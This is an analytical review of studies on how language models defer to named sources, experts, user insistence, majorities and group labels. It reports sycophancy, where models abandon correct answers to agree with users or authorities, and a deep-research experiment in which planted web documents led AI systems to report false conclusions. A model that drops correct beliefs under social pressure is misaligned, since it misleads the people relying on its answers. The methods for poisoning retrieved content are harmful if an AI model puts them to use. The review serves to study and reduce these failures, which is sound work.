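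Their article drew fifteen commentaries, including one from Petty's group and one from Chaiken's. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) replied to them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. The dual-process view already contained a partial reply to the article. Petty and Cacioppo allow a source to serve as an argument, and they count even elaborate reasoning about a speaker as peripheral if it bypasses the merits of the case. A theory with one route also has to explain in some other way why beliefs formed centrally should last longer. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, a later comparison of the two models, concludes that the unimodel explains nothing that Petty and Cacioppo's model cannot, and that the distinction between the routes helps to explain when and how attitudes change.

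Much of this dispute is about whether two processes occur in people's heads, and the behavioural definition used for language models doesn't depend on the answer. The distinction is worth keeping because a model that weighs an expert's argument has some chance of noticing an error that it would repeat if it just followed the expert.

The unimodel also does not settle whether following a given cue is reasonable. It treats "experts are right" as evidence for anyone who believes it, but applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how often the experts in question are actually right.

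### Separating reasonable shifts from sycophantic ones

Atwell and colleagues built BASIL to make this distinction for language models without needing to know the right answers. They asked models to predict how 500 unfinished conversations would end and to judge 500 scenarios for morality or cultural acceptability. For each item, they asked the model how probable the outcome was before it saw a piece of evidence, and how probable that evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates gives the probability it should reach after seeing the evidence.

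Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal. It puts the chance of a conciliatory remark at 60% if there will be a deal and 20% if there won't. After the remark, it should put the chance of a deal at 67%. If it gives 85% once the user has predicted a deal, BASIL records an error of 18 points.

By this measure, the user's opinion did surprisingly little harm overall. Atwell and colleagues found that adding it to a prompt changed the six models' typical error by between −0.03 and +0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The opinion increased the error when a model had already gone too far and reduced it when a model had not gone far enough. This is largely arithmetic, since raising an estimate makes it worse if it is already too high and better if it is too low, unless it overshoots.

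A more basic problem is that the benchmark gives the user's opinion no weight, although Atwell and colleagues write that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. If the user in the example is right about such negotiations 70% of the time and has independent grounds for the prediction, the model should go from 67% to 82%, so its answer of 85% is nearly right. However, in the main prompts the user believes in the outcome because of the same evidence the model has just seen, so the opinion may add little to it.

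The comparison between the user and a third party is more informative. The two prompts are identical except that one says "I believe" and the other gives a randomly chosen first name. Any reason to take a stranger's opinion seriously applies about equally to the user's, unless the model has reason to think the user knows more. Hearing the opinion from the user instead of a stranger shifted the models further towards it, multiplying the odds by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model (0.07 and 1.16 in log-odds). This is good evidence of sycophancy in the Llama model, although results from six small or older models are weak evidence about the best current ones.

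The comparison with the no-opinion prompt is less well controlled, because that prompt asks the model to suppose that the evidence is known to be true, while the main opinion prompts mention the evidence only as somebody's reason for their opinion.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B towards the Bayesian benchmark. One of their two methods cut the extra shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but raised the shift towards the third party from about zero to 0.66. The model treated the two more alike partly because it deferred more to the third party, so a lower sycophancy score of this kind does not necessarily mean that the model follows cues less.

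### Judge the argument, or consider who makes it?

A source can be a good reason to believe a conclusion without making the argument for it any better. Language models don't always separate a source's credibility from an argument's strength. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to rate the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt 0.65 when it had no named author. It rated the same text 0.58 when the named source was the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats, and explained that the position was surprising for that source.

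In another run, the model's score for an argument to reform the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism, was named as its author. This time the model reasoned that the case must be strong to have changed his mind. It thus counted a surprising position against one argument and in favour of another.

The model also endorsed two conflicting norms without explaining when each applies. It wrote at the end of one conversation that an argument's strength depends on its reasoning and evidence, not on who makes it, and at the end of another that considering the source is important. These closing remarks may have had little to do with how it produced the ratings. Also, because Loi usually presented all the versions of an argument in one conversation, earlier ratings could have affected later ones.

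Loi followed this up with a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), which collected 2,976 ratings in separate requests from five chat models and an automated evaluator. GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments about American AI policy were:

| Argument | From CODEPINK, an anti-war group | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

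The gap appeared only for the national-security argument, which is an odd one for an anti-war group to make. A general preference for College Republicans would have raised their ratings for both texts. Not every model showed this pattern; for GPT-4o, the gap between sources never changed by more than 0.05 from one text to the other. The study didn't test the texts without a named author, so we can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' name raised it.

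Loi argues that neither norm is right everywhere. The author is irrelevant when a reader can inspect the whole case, as with a proof, but matters when the reader has to rely on testimony. An unexpected position can make testimony more credible, as when a tobacco executive admits, against their own interests, that smoking is harmful. But this holds only if the executive really said it. Loi therefore wants models to judge three things separately: how good the reasoning is, how credible the source is, and how likely it is that the source made the argument. If a model judges that CODEPINK may not have written the national-security argument, that is a reason to question the byline but not to rate the reasoning lower.

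Loi would rather have models reason about when a source counts in each case than follow rules written by developers, because Loi thinks what people and institutions stand to lose by speaking out varies too much for any list to cover. But a model reasoning case by case may rely on a stereotype. In a study by Germani and Spitale (2025) that Loi discusses, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese individual would be expected to share the government's position. Loi responds that expectations about a source should rest on its documented commitments.

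In experiments, whether it is reasonable to follow a source cue depends largely on what the model is asked to rate. If it is rating the strength of an argument, the source should matter only where the premises rest on its word, but if it is rating whether the conclusion is true, a source effect may be right. A cue can also change a model's rating without changing the decision that follows. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer as slightly more reliable when a label presented it as their own than when the label named another source, yet they corrected wrong answers every time under either label. The errors may have been too easy to spot for a small effect on corrections to show.

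### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says they should not change their stance solely to agree with the user, and that the facts in their answers to objective questions should not depend on how the user phrases the question. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a user's wish for agreement has a likelihood ratio near 1. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says their confidence should match the evidence and reasoning, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. An official body's view can still be evidence under this norm, but it isn't conclusive.

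Anthropic makes an exception to the rule that Claude should follow the better argument. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and Claude is meant to keep to them even when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for breaking one. Claude may grant that the argument is interesting and plausible and still refuse, so the norm restricts its actions but not its beliefs. The norm also has a Bayesian justification, since a model's judgement that an argument is sound is itself a report from a partly reliable source, and the ceiling applies to it too. If people who want help with such weapons are the ones most likely to offer clever arguments for providing it, the model should have considerable doubt even about an argument in which it can find no flaw.

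## How far do models defer to named experts and sources?

Researchers can measure a cue effect by keeping a claim fixed and changing only who endorses it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026), Abhinav Kumar and Paras Chopra did this with eight models and trivia questions. Each question offered two answers. One, for example, asked whether the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus or Saturn. The models first answered the question alone, then saw it again under a note that began "According to the verified source" and stated the wrong answer. In another version, the user claimed to be "a domain expert" and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

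In seven of the eight models, the source's note flipped between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. The last column of the table compares how much each of the two endorsements raised the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers with no note | Correct answers flipped by the source | Expert user's effect as a share of the source's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9% | 88% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 53% | 83% | 75% |
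| OLMo-2 | 18% | 83% | about equal |
| GPT-OSS | 23% | 65% | 26% |
| Gemma-4 | 10% | 63% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 45% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 45% | no user effect |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3% | 1% | neither had an effect |

Flip rates are easier to interpret for models that answered well before seeing a note. OLMo-3.1 initially got 53% of the questions wrong, which is no better than chance. Many of its correct answers were probably guesses, so it had little reason to keep them. Grok-4.20 is a clearer case. It answered 91% of the questions correctly by itself, then abandoned nearly nine in ten of those answers when a source with no stated track record contradicted them.

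Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never followed the wrong source, although the same prompts moved the other seven models. Its 1% rate excludes nearly a quarter of its answers, which the scoring program could not read, but those answers are unlikely to hide an effect as large as the other models showed. Kumar and Chopra could not find out why it differed because Google does not release the model's internal workings.

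The wording of the note also mattered. All five models with downloadable weights flipped least often when the note read "One source suggests the answer might be" the wrong one, and most often when it cited the verified source. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after the hedged note, hardly more than with no note. This rose to 21% when the note described the answer as "strongly suggested", and to about 67% when it cited the verified source. Every note named the same wrong answer, so mentioning that answer cannot by itself explain the difference. Some of the difference is desirable, since "might be" expresses less certainty.

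### Finding the cue inside the model

Kumar and Chopra also examined whether a model handles the two endorsements the same way internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Kumar and Chopra recorded the activations for many questions with and without the source's note, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is an activation direction, which captures how the activations typically change when a source endorses an answer. They found a direction for the expert user in the same way, and a third, as a control, for the general persona of a helpful assistant.

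A direction may only be a sign that the note is there, just as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm but doesn't cause it. To test for a cause, Kumar and Chopra removed the direction while the model was reading the prompt:

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), removal leaves (0, 4). This changes neither the note in the prompt nor the rest of the activations. If the model now gives the right answer, the part Kumar and Chopra removed was helping to produce the wrong one.

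The table shows how removal changed the share of questions on which three of the models gave the endorsed wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | After the source's endorsement | After the user's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
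| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the assistant direction changed these shares by less than 3 points. If a single mechanism produced both kinds of agreement, removing either the source direction or the user direction should weaken both. In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction had the largest effect on agreement with the source, and removing the user direction had the largest effect on agreement with the user, which suggests two mechanisms. The evidence from OLMo-3.1 is mixed. Removing its user direction didn't change its agreement with the source, but removing its source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

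The two mechanisms must also have a lot in common. In these three models, the source and user directions are only about 6 to 26 degrees apart, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 90. Removing one should therefore remove most of the other, so the separate effects are surprising. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents who it was, but they did not isolate the shared part to check this. They also chose the layers where removal had the largest effect, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well the method works.

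A second test avoids some of these problems. Kumar and Chopra used prompts that described the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user", then quoted the same one-sentence endorsement. They took the difference between the source's and the user's activations, removed what the two had in common, and added or subtracted the remainder while the model read the endorsement. They fixed the settings in advance and used 512 new questions for each model. Shifting the activations from "source" towards "user" lowered agreement with the source by 11 points in Qwen3.5, 31 in GPT-OSS and 19 in OLMo-3.1, which was 55–61% of the gap between the two speakers. Shifting them the other way raised agreement with the user by similar amounts.

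This is good evidence that these models carry a signal about who is speaking, and that the signal affects whether they accept the claim. It is weaker evidence that the signal is specifically about sources and users. In these prompts, the source was a verified expert and the user had no stated credentials, so the signal could instead be about how reliable the speaker sounds.

The internal results do not extend to every model. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 70 points, about as much as removing the source direction did (66 points), so its deference may come from a general tendency to act as a cooperative assistant. Gemma-4 often followed the source, but removing a direction fitted to the source's endorsements lowered its rate of wrong answers only from 59% to 56%. In that model, the direction seems to have tracked how authoritative the note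 sounded without controlling the answer.

Kumar and Chopra removed the same kind of direction from Qwen3.5, and its share of wrong answers after the source's note fell from 43% to 5%. But they did not test whether the model still accepted correct answers from the source, and a model that ignored all sources would get the same score.

### When the user claims to be the expert

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions along with a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time, although the user gave no reasons or credentials. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject, the claim made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues concluded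 that the models respond to the opinion and ignore the user's claimed expertise.

They also rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user attributed the opinion to a beginner or an expert, referred to as "they". Averaging their published rates gives a result that they omit from their conclusion.

| Models | Who holds the opinion | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained to follow instructions | The user ("I") | 58% | 56% |
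| Four trained to follow instructions | Somebody else ("they") | 35% | 44% |
| Three without that training | The user ("I") | 69% | 70% |
| Three without that training | Somebody else ("they") | 55% | 54% |

In the four models trained to follow instructions, attributing expertise to someone other than the user raised agreement by about 9 points, with increases of 6 to 11 points across the models. Agreement did not rise when users claimed expertise themselves. These models may have learned to give such claims little weight because anyone can type that they are a professor, though the user also typed the description of the other expert.

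The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they made different comparisons. Kumar and Chopra never compared an expert user with an ordinary one in otherwise identical prompts, so they did not test whether claiming expertise helped. They found that an expert user usually influences a model less than a verified source does, while Wang and colleagues found that an expert user influences it no more than a beginner does. Both findings could be true of the same model.

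Wang and colleagues' models agreed more with the user than with a third party, whereas most of Kumar and Chopra's agreed more with the source than with the user. Wording explains part of this difference. A "verified source" suggests that somebody has checked the claim, while an expert who "believes" it is offering an opinion. Kumar and Chopra's user was also only "pretty sure". When they gave both speakers the same sentence, the gap between source and user in GPT-OSS shrank from 87 points to 50, and when they presented the speaker and claim as labelled fields, it shrank to 39. The gaps in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 shrank in the same proportion. Roughly half of the original gap therefore came from how the endorsements were phrased.

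The two studies also used different models. Wang and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), all released by early 2025. Developers have since worked to stop their models agreeing with users, which would explain why an expert user had no effect on GPT-5.4 and almost none on Grok-4.20. OLMo-2, the oldest of Kumar and Chopra's eight models, responded about equally to the user and the source. Qwen3.5 fits this explanation less well, since it is recent and still followed the user nearly as much as the source. Nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same models, so this is the least certain of the three explanations.

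Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the models' activations. The activations for beginner, intermediate and expert users were almost the same, so they inferred that the models do not represent expertise at all. This inference is shaky because even a small difference in activations can matter. Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were also almost the same, but removing one had a very different effect from removing the other. Researchers have to intervene on a difference to find out whether it matters.

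### Ranks, groups and institutions

Third-party expertise has a much larger effect when the prompt gives the expert's precise professional title. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested eleven open models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added one line to the questions saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B, and they used four ranks in each field. One of the clearest results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54% of medical exam questions correctly without an endorsement. The table shows how each endorsement changed its accuracy, in percentage points.

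| Who endorsed the answer | Endorsed answer was right | Endorsed answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A physician's suggestion could raise or lower the number of questions the model got right by more than a third of the total. A first-year student's suggestion made the model do worse even when it was correct. The model's response also doesn't match the source's knowledge very closely. The biggest difference is between the chief resident and the physician, although a chief resident is already a qualified doctor and may well be just as good at exam questions.

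Mammen and colleagues report that models trained to reason before answering were about as susceptible to a title as the others. However, they read the answers directly from the models' probabilities for A, B, C and D, without letting the models write out any reasoning. The result shows that training for reasoning does not remove a title's influence, but the study did not test whether writing out the reasoning does.

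Experts also have more influence than friends or other language models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The others were "domain experts", friends or other language models, and they were right half the time. With nine in the group, the models gave the wrong answer in these shares of the cases where the group was wrong:

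| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same influence as language models. Each figure includes some errors the models would have made anyway. On reading comprehension, the four models got 10–12% of questions wrong when they saw no group, so nine language models raised the error rate only slightly, while nine experts raised it a lot. Larger groups had more influence, but the group's label mattered more than its size. Agreement among nine experts would be strong evidence if they had reached their answers independently, but the prompts did not say whether they had.

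In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj presented models with opposite answers from a person and another language model. The models changed their original answers on only 4–13% of questions. When they did change, they sided with the person 81–95% of the time if the person was an expert, but only 28–40% of the time if the person was a friend. They therefore gave a friend's answer slightly less weight than another language model's.

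In all these experiments, the models could draw on their own knowledge. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) prevented this by using invented people, buildings and events. It gave thirteen open models two tables that disagreed about one fact. Both versions were equally plausible, so the models had only the source to help them choose. They generally preferred a government agency to a newspaper, and either of those to a private individual or a social media account. Eleven of the thirteen ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Following the better source is sensible here, since the models would otherwise have to guess.

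But the models did not keep to the policy. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a social media user's table, all thirteen models shifted to favouring it over the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two users, the models still favoured the government's. Repeating the table influenced the models more than adding a second source, which is the opposite of what would happen if they treated sources as evidence.

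Models' answers about which sources are credible do not reliably predict which sources they follow either. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the facts the models had chosen. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model clearly favoured one source when asked and the other when choosing between facts.

### Endorsements without reasons

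None of these endorsements came with an argument, so the experiments measure how much a cue changes a model's confidence, but not how much weight the cue has relative to reasons. Suppose two models both become 40 points more confident in a diagnosis when a physician endorses it. An experiment with bare endorsements would give them the same score. Now suppose the physician explains the diagnosis, and the explanation contains an obvious mistake. One model returns to its original confidence, and the other stays 40 points higher. The first relied on the physician only until it had an argument to evaluate, while the second is on the peripheral route.

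Even an ideal central updater would show a source effect in an experiment that names a source but gives no argument, because it would have nothing else to weigh. Chaiken and Maheswaran found that participants with a lot at stake ignored *Consumer Reports* when its arguments were weak, which they could not have found by showing the magazine's name alone. The trivia experiments test the source cue against what the model already knows, but recalling that Ophelia orbits Uranus is different from judging someone else's argument.

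Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic message in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They studied deep-research systems, in which a language model plans an investigation, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion, such as that a chemistry program had a feature it lacks. They planted documents supporting it among the search results and counted how often the final report endorsed it as true. They tested two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. No report endorsed the false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7% did when a single document was planted.

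With up to three documents, the systems adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the publisher had high authority, such as a famous research institute. The rate was 57.7% for medium-authority publishers, such as trade journals, and 46.2% for low-authority ones, such as hobbyist forums. Zhu and colleagues instructed the program that wrote the documents to change only the apparent publisher and web address and to keep the quality of the writing the same. The 14.8-point difference between high and low authority is therefore a fairly clean measure of a cue effect. The effect is modest, since nearly half of the reports accepted the false claim even from low-authority publishers.

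The type of document made a bigger difference:

| Type of document | False conclusion adopted |
|---|---|
| Academic paper | 61.0% |
| Blog | 53.0% |
| News article | 44.0% |
| Social media post | 37.5% |

Zhu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that looking like a paper is a stronger cue than authority, because the papers and posts differed in more than looks. The papers ran to 1,200–2,000 words, with methods and detailed results, while the posts had 120–300 words and stated their numbers without citations. A system that weighed the apparent evidence would also favor the paper, even though the evidence was fabricated. The comparison of publishers also used only papers, so even the hobbyist forum appeared to have published an academic paper, which may have made models more likely to adopt its conclusion. In Gemini Deep Research, the one commercial system they tested,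 authority had the larger effect. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of cases from high-authority publishers and 8% from low-authority ones, a larger gap than between papers and posts (54% and 28%).

A scholarly style may nevertheless work as a cue by itself. Mammen and colleagues computed an activation direction from answers written in the style of a professor and of a school pupil, without mentioning anyone's title. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, models were less inclined to follow a physician who endorsed a wrong answer. This suggests that the models process scholarly style and titles in related ways.

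The models in the deep-research experiment could have caught the errors, but they mostly did not check claims that turned up in the middle of a longer task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five language models with web search had each judged its central claim false. Three of those five also ran the research systems, where they adopted the false conclusions. An instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it lowered DeerFlow's adoption rate from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

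## How far do pressure, majorities and favours move models?

A physician's endorsement is some evidence for a diagnosis, but a user's insistence, praise or favours are almost no evidence for a claim. A majority's opinion is stronger evidence if its members judged independently.

### Insistence

Chen and colleagues tested the simplest kind of insistence, objecting without giving a reason, on three small open models. They used only questions that each model had reliably answered correctly. The objection overturned 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's answers, 10.7% of Mistral-7B's and 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's. All three models also gave in more often when the user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

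Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, studied longer conversations with six models. They used 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a text is hateful, and sent up to four messages supporting the wrong answer. Depending on the condition, the messages repeated the claim, argued for it, cited credible sources or appealed to emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again but left the repeated question and its answer out of the conversation, so a polite concession did not count as a changed answer. The table shows how often each model resisted.

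| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 43% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 58% | 29% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 61% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45% | 13% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4% | 2% | 5% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes after the first message. The larger Qwen model gave way more than the smaller one in two of the three subjects, so size did not guarantee resistance. These figures slightly overstate the resistance of weak models, because a question that a model got wrong from the start counts as resisted. They also combine the effects of insistence and argument, since only one of the four kinds of message was pure repetition.

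Huang and colleagues tested individual cues by adding them to the same conversations, using a scheme from communication research that separates a message's source, content and receiver. The effects varied too much between models to support any general rule. Presenting the source as "one of us" lowered resistance by 1.5 to 7 points in Llama 3.3-70B and the two Qwen models, but raised it by 17 to 20 points in Mistral 7B. Rewording the messages politely raised Llama 3.2-3B's resistance on general knowledge from 4% to 24%. Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem lowered its resistance by about 19 points.

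Asking models to rate their confidence had equally uneven effects. People tend to hold an attitude more firmly after expressing it repeatedly, so Huang and colleagues expected that models might resist more if they rated their confidence with each answer. Resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance on hateful texts dropped from 61% to 5%, while Mistral 7B's on general knowledge rose from 9% to 45%. The reason is unclear, but the request can itself change how much a model resists, which is a problem for anyone who uses confidence ratings to measure belief.

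Training models to resist persuasion worked for some of them. Huang and colleagues trained each model on 400 cases in which it had given in to persuasion, and compared this with simply instructing the model to maintain correct answers.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33% | 60% | 63% |
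| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9% | 25% | 12% |

Where training helped, a one-sentence instruction alone produced most of the gain. A more serious limitation is that every message argued for a wrong answer, so a model that had learned to reject all persuasion would score 100%. The models could therefore have become harder to persuade without getting better at judging which messages to accept.

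### Confident claims, old models and new

In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) tested a wider range of models, 22 in all, but applied pressure only once per question. They asked each model 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once neutrally and once with a confident false claim from someone who professed expertise. The share of answers that matched the false claim ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 80% for GPT-4 and 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B. The probability GPT-4 assigned to the false answer also rose by an average of 69 percentage points.

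This "follow rate" overstates the claim's influence because it includes questions where the model had already chosen the same wrong answer. GPT-5 matched the claim 47 times, but 35 of those answers were unchanged. Of the 1,201 questions it had answered correctly, it switched to the false answer on 7, or 0.6%. GPT-4 switched on 698 of the 939 it had answered correctly, or 74%.

The drop from 74% to 0.6% is strong evidence that developers can nearly eliminate this kind of deference, but the result may not extend to other kinds. The claims in PARROT came from the user, and some recent models that ignore an expert user still follow a "verified source". PARROT also never presents the same claim without credentials, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of confident assertion.

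### Moral and factual questions

Models may be more open to influence when no answer is clearly correct. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a seven-point scale, then read an argument for a position one to six points from their own.

The models moved a larger share of the way towards an argument's position when it was close to their own. They closed 30–50% of the gap when the positions were at most two points apart, but only 7–24% when they were four or more points apart. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness, as rated by a separate judge, did not explain the pattern.

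Wang and Koch then tested four of the models on 17 factual questions. Distance had no reliable effect in three of them, and the fourth, Qwen-3.7-Max, gave no extra probability to the position it was urged to adopt at any distance. Wang and Koch conclude that the distance effect is specific to moral judgement. That is plausible, but 17 questions are few. The scale also means something different for facts, because the midpoint between true and false only expresses doubt, while the midpoint of a moral scale is a compromise that someone might defend.

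Wang and Koch regard the effect of a position's distance as a bias inherited from people, but it could also be rational updating under Bayes' rule. A model that already gives some probability to nearby positions and almost none to distant ones should move more towards the nearby ones on equally good evidence.

GPT-4o's behaviour in a second experiment is harder to defend as good reasoning. Wang and Koch chose a position that the model had not favoured and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred that position in 91% of cases when told it was its own previous answer, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. This resembles Cialdini's principle of consistency, and the word "your" accounted for most of the effect. The effect was much weaker in newer models. In GPT-5.4, the gap between its own supposed answer and another AI's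 was only 5 points.

### How large a majority?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Many repeated the actors' answer at least some of the time. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the effect reached its full size with a majority of three.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) adapted Asch's experiment for six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They replaced the lines with ten sentences, each missing a word, such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model filled each blank 100 times to show how often it preferred each word. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants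 had all picked the word it liked less.

When a model already chose both words regularly, one participant raised the share of answers for the less popular word by an average of 22 points, and ten raised it by 49. Going from five participants to ten changed the average by less than 3 points. Models differed widely. With ten participants, the share rose by 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

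The alternative word mattered at least as much as the number of participants. With ten participants, the models shifted by 30 points towards a close synonym they had never produced themselves, by 24 towards a word with a partly similar meaning, and by 0 towards a word that changed the sentence's meaning. Switching between two suitable words makes little difference to accuracy, and other people's choices are reasonable evidence about which word sounds natural. The experiment therefore shows that a majority can sway current models when a decision is close, but does not show that it can make them give up a correct factual belief.

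If the participants had judged independently, the second five should have added as much evidence as the first five. A model that is not influenced further by participants beyond the fifth is either ignoring evidence or treating the participants as likely to share the same error, which is often sensible. An earlier study, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), found that larger groups had more influence when they were unanimous, but adding participants who disagreed with one another made little difference.

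On questions with right answers, a majority can correct a model as well as mislead it, but Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) conclude in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that misleading it is much easier. They showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

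Qu and colleagues' comparison exaggerates the difference between the effects of wrong and right peers. The starting point was a divided group in which three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so it already favoured the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%), yet by Qu and colleagues' measure, wrong peers moved it by 91 points and right ones by only 43. The questions that models initially got wrong were probably also harder. It is safer to conclude that these models discriminated poorly between right and wrong majorities.

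A single ally can help a model withstand opposition. In another experiment by Wang and Koch, a model discussed a moral dilemma with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. The two weakest models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more copies opposed them. The five stronger models kept or gained confidence when two copies opposed them and one supported them, and three of the five were more confident in this case than when all three copies agreed with them. When all three copies opposed them, the stronger models gave up their initial position in 41.5% of cases and the weaker ones in 91.5%. The copies gave reasons, so the ally may have helped by supplying an argument as well as by breaking the consensus.

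### Shared identity and an audience

The influence of a majority also depends on whether it belongs to the model's own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave twelve open models questions they could answer alone, along with the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong letter and gave no reasons. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when they shared the model's group and 7.6% when they belonged to another group.

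Group membership affected conformity even when the groups were arbitrary. Models assigned to "Group Blue" followed a blue majority 16.4% of the time and a green one 4.2%. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, cited by Soffer and colleagues, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with another. A colour label is no evidence about which answer is correct (its likelihood ratio is 1), so treating the two majorities differently is an error, even when it protects the model from a wrong majority.

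Having an ally did not help these models, although it helped Wang and Koch's. When one peer from the other group gave the correct answer, conformity to the model's own group rose to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason before answering worked much better. It halved conformity to unlabelled peers to 6.7% and reduced the gap in conformity between the two kinds of group from 9 percentage points to 2.5.

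Models may sometimes conform to get along with others. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether a group should display apples or bananas in a room. They assigned each model a private preference and told it that other members wanted the other fruit. Four of the six models sided with the others more often when everyone would see their names and votes. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to that, but it conformed more when told that the vote would affect its later evaluation.

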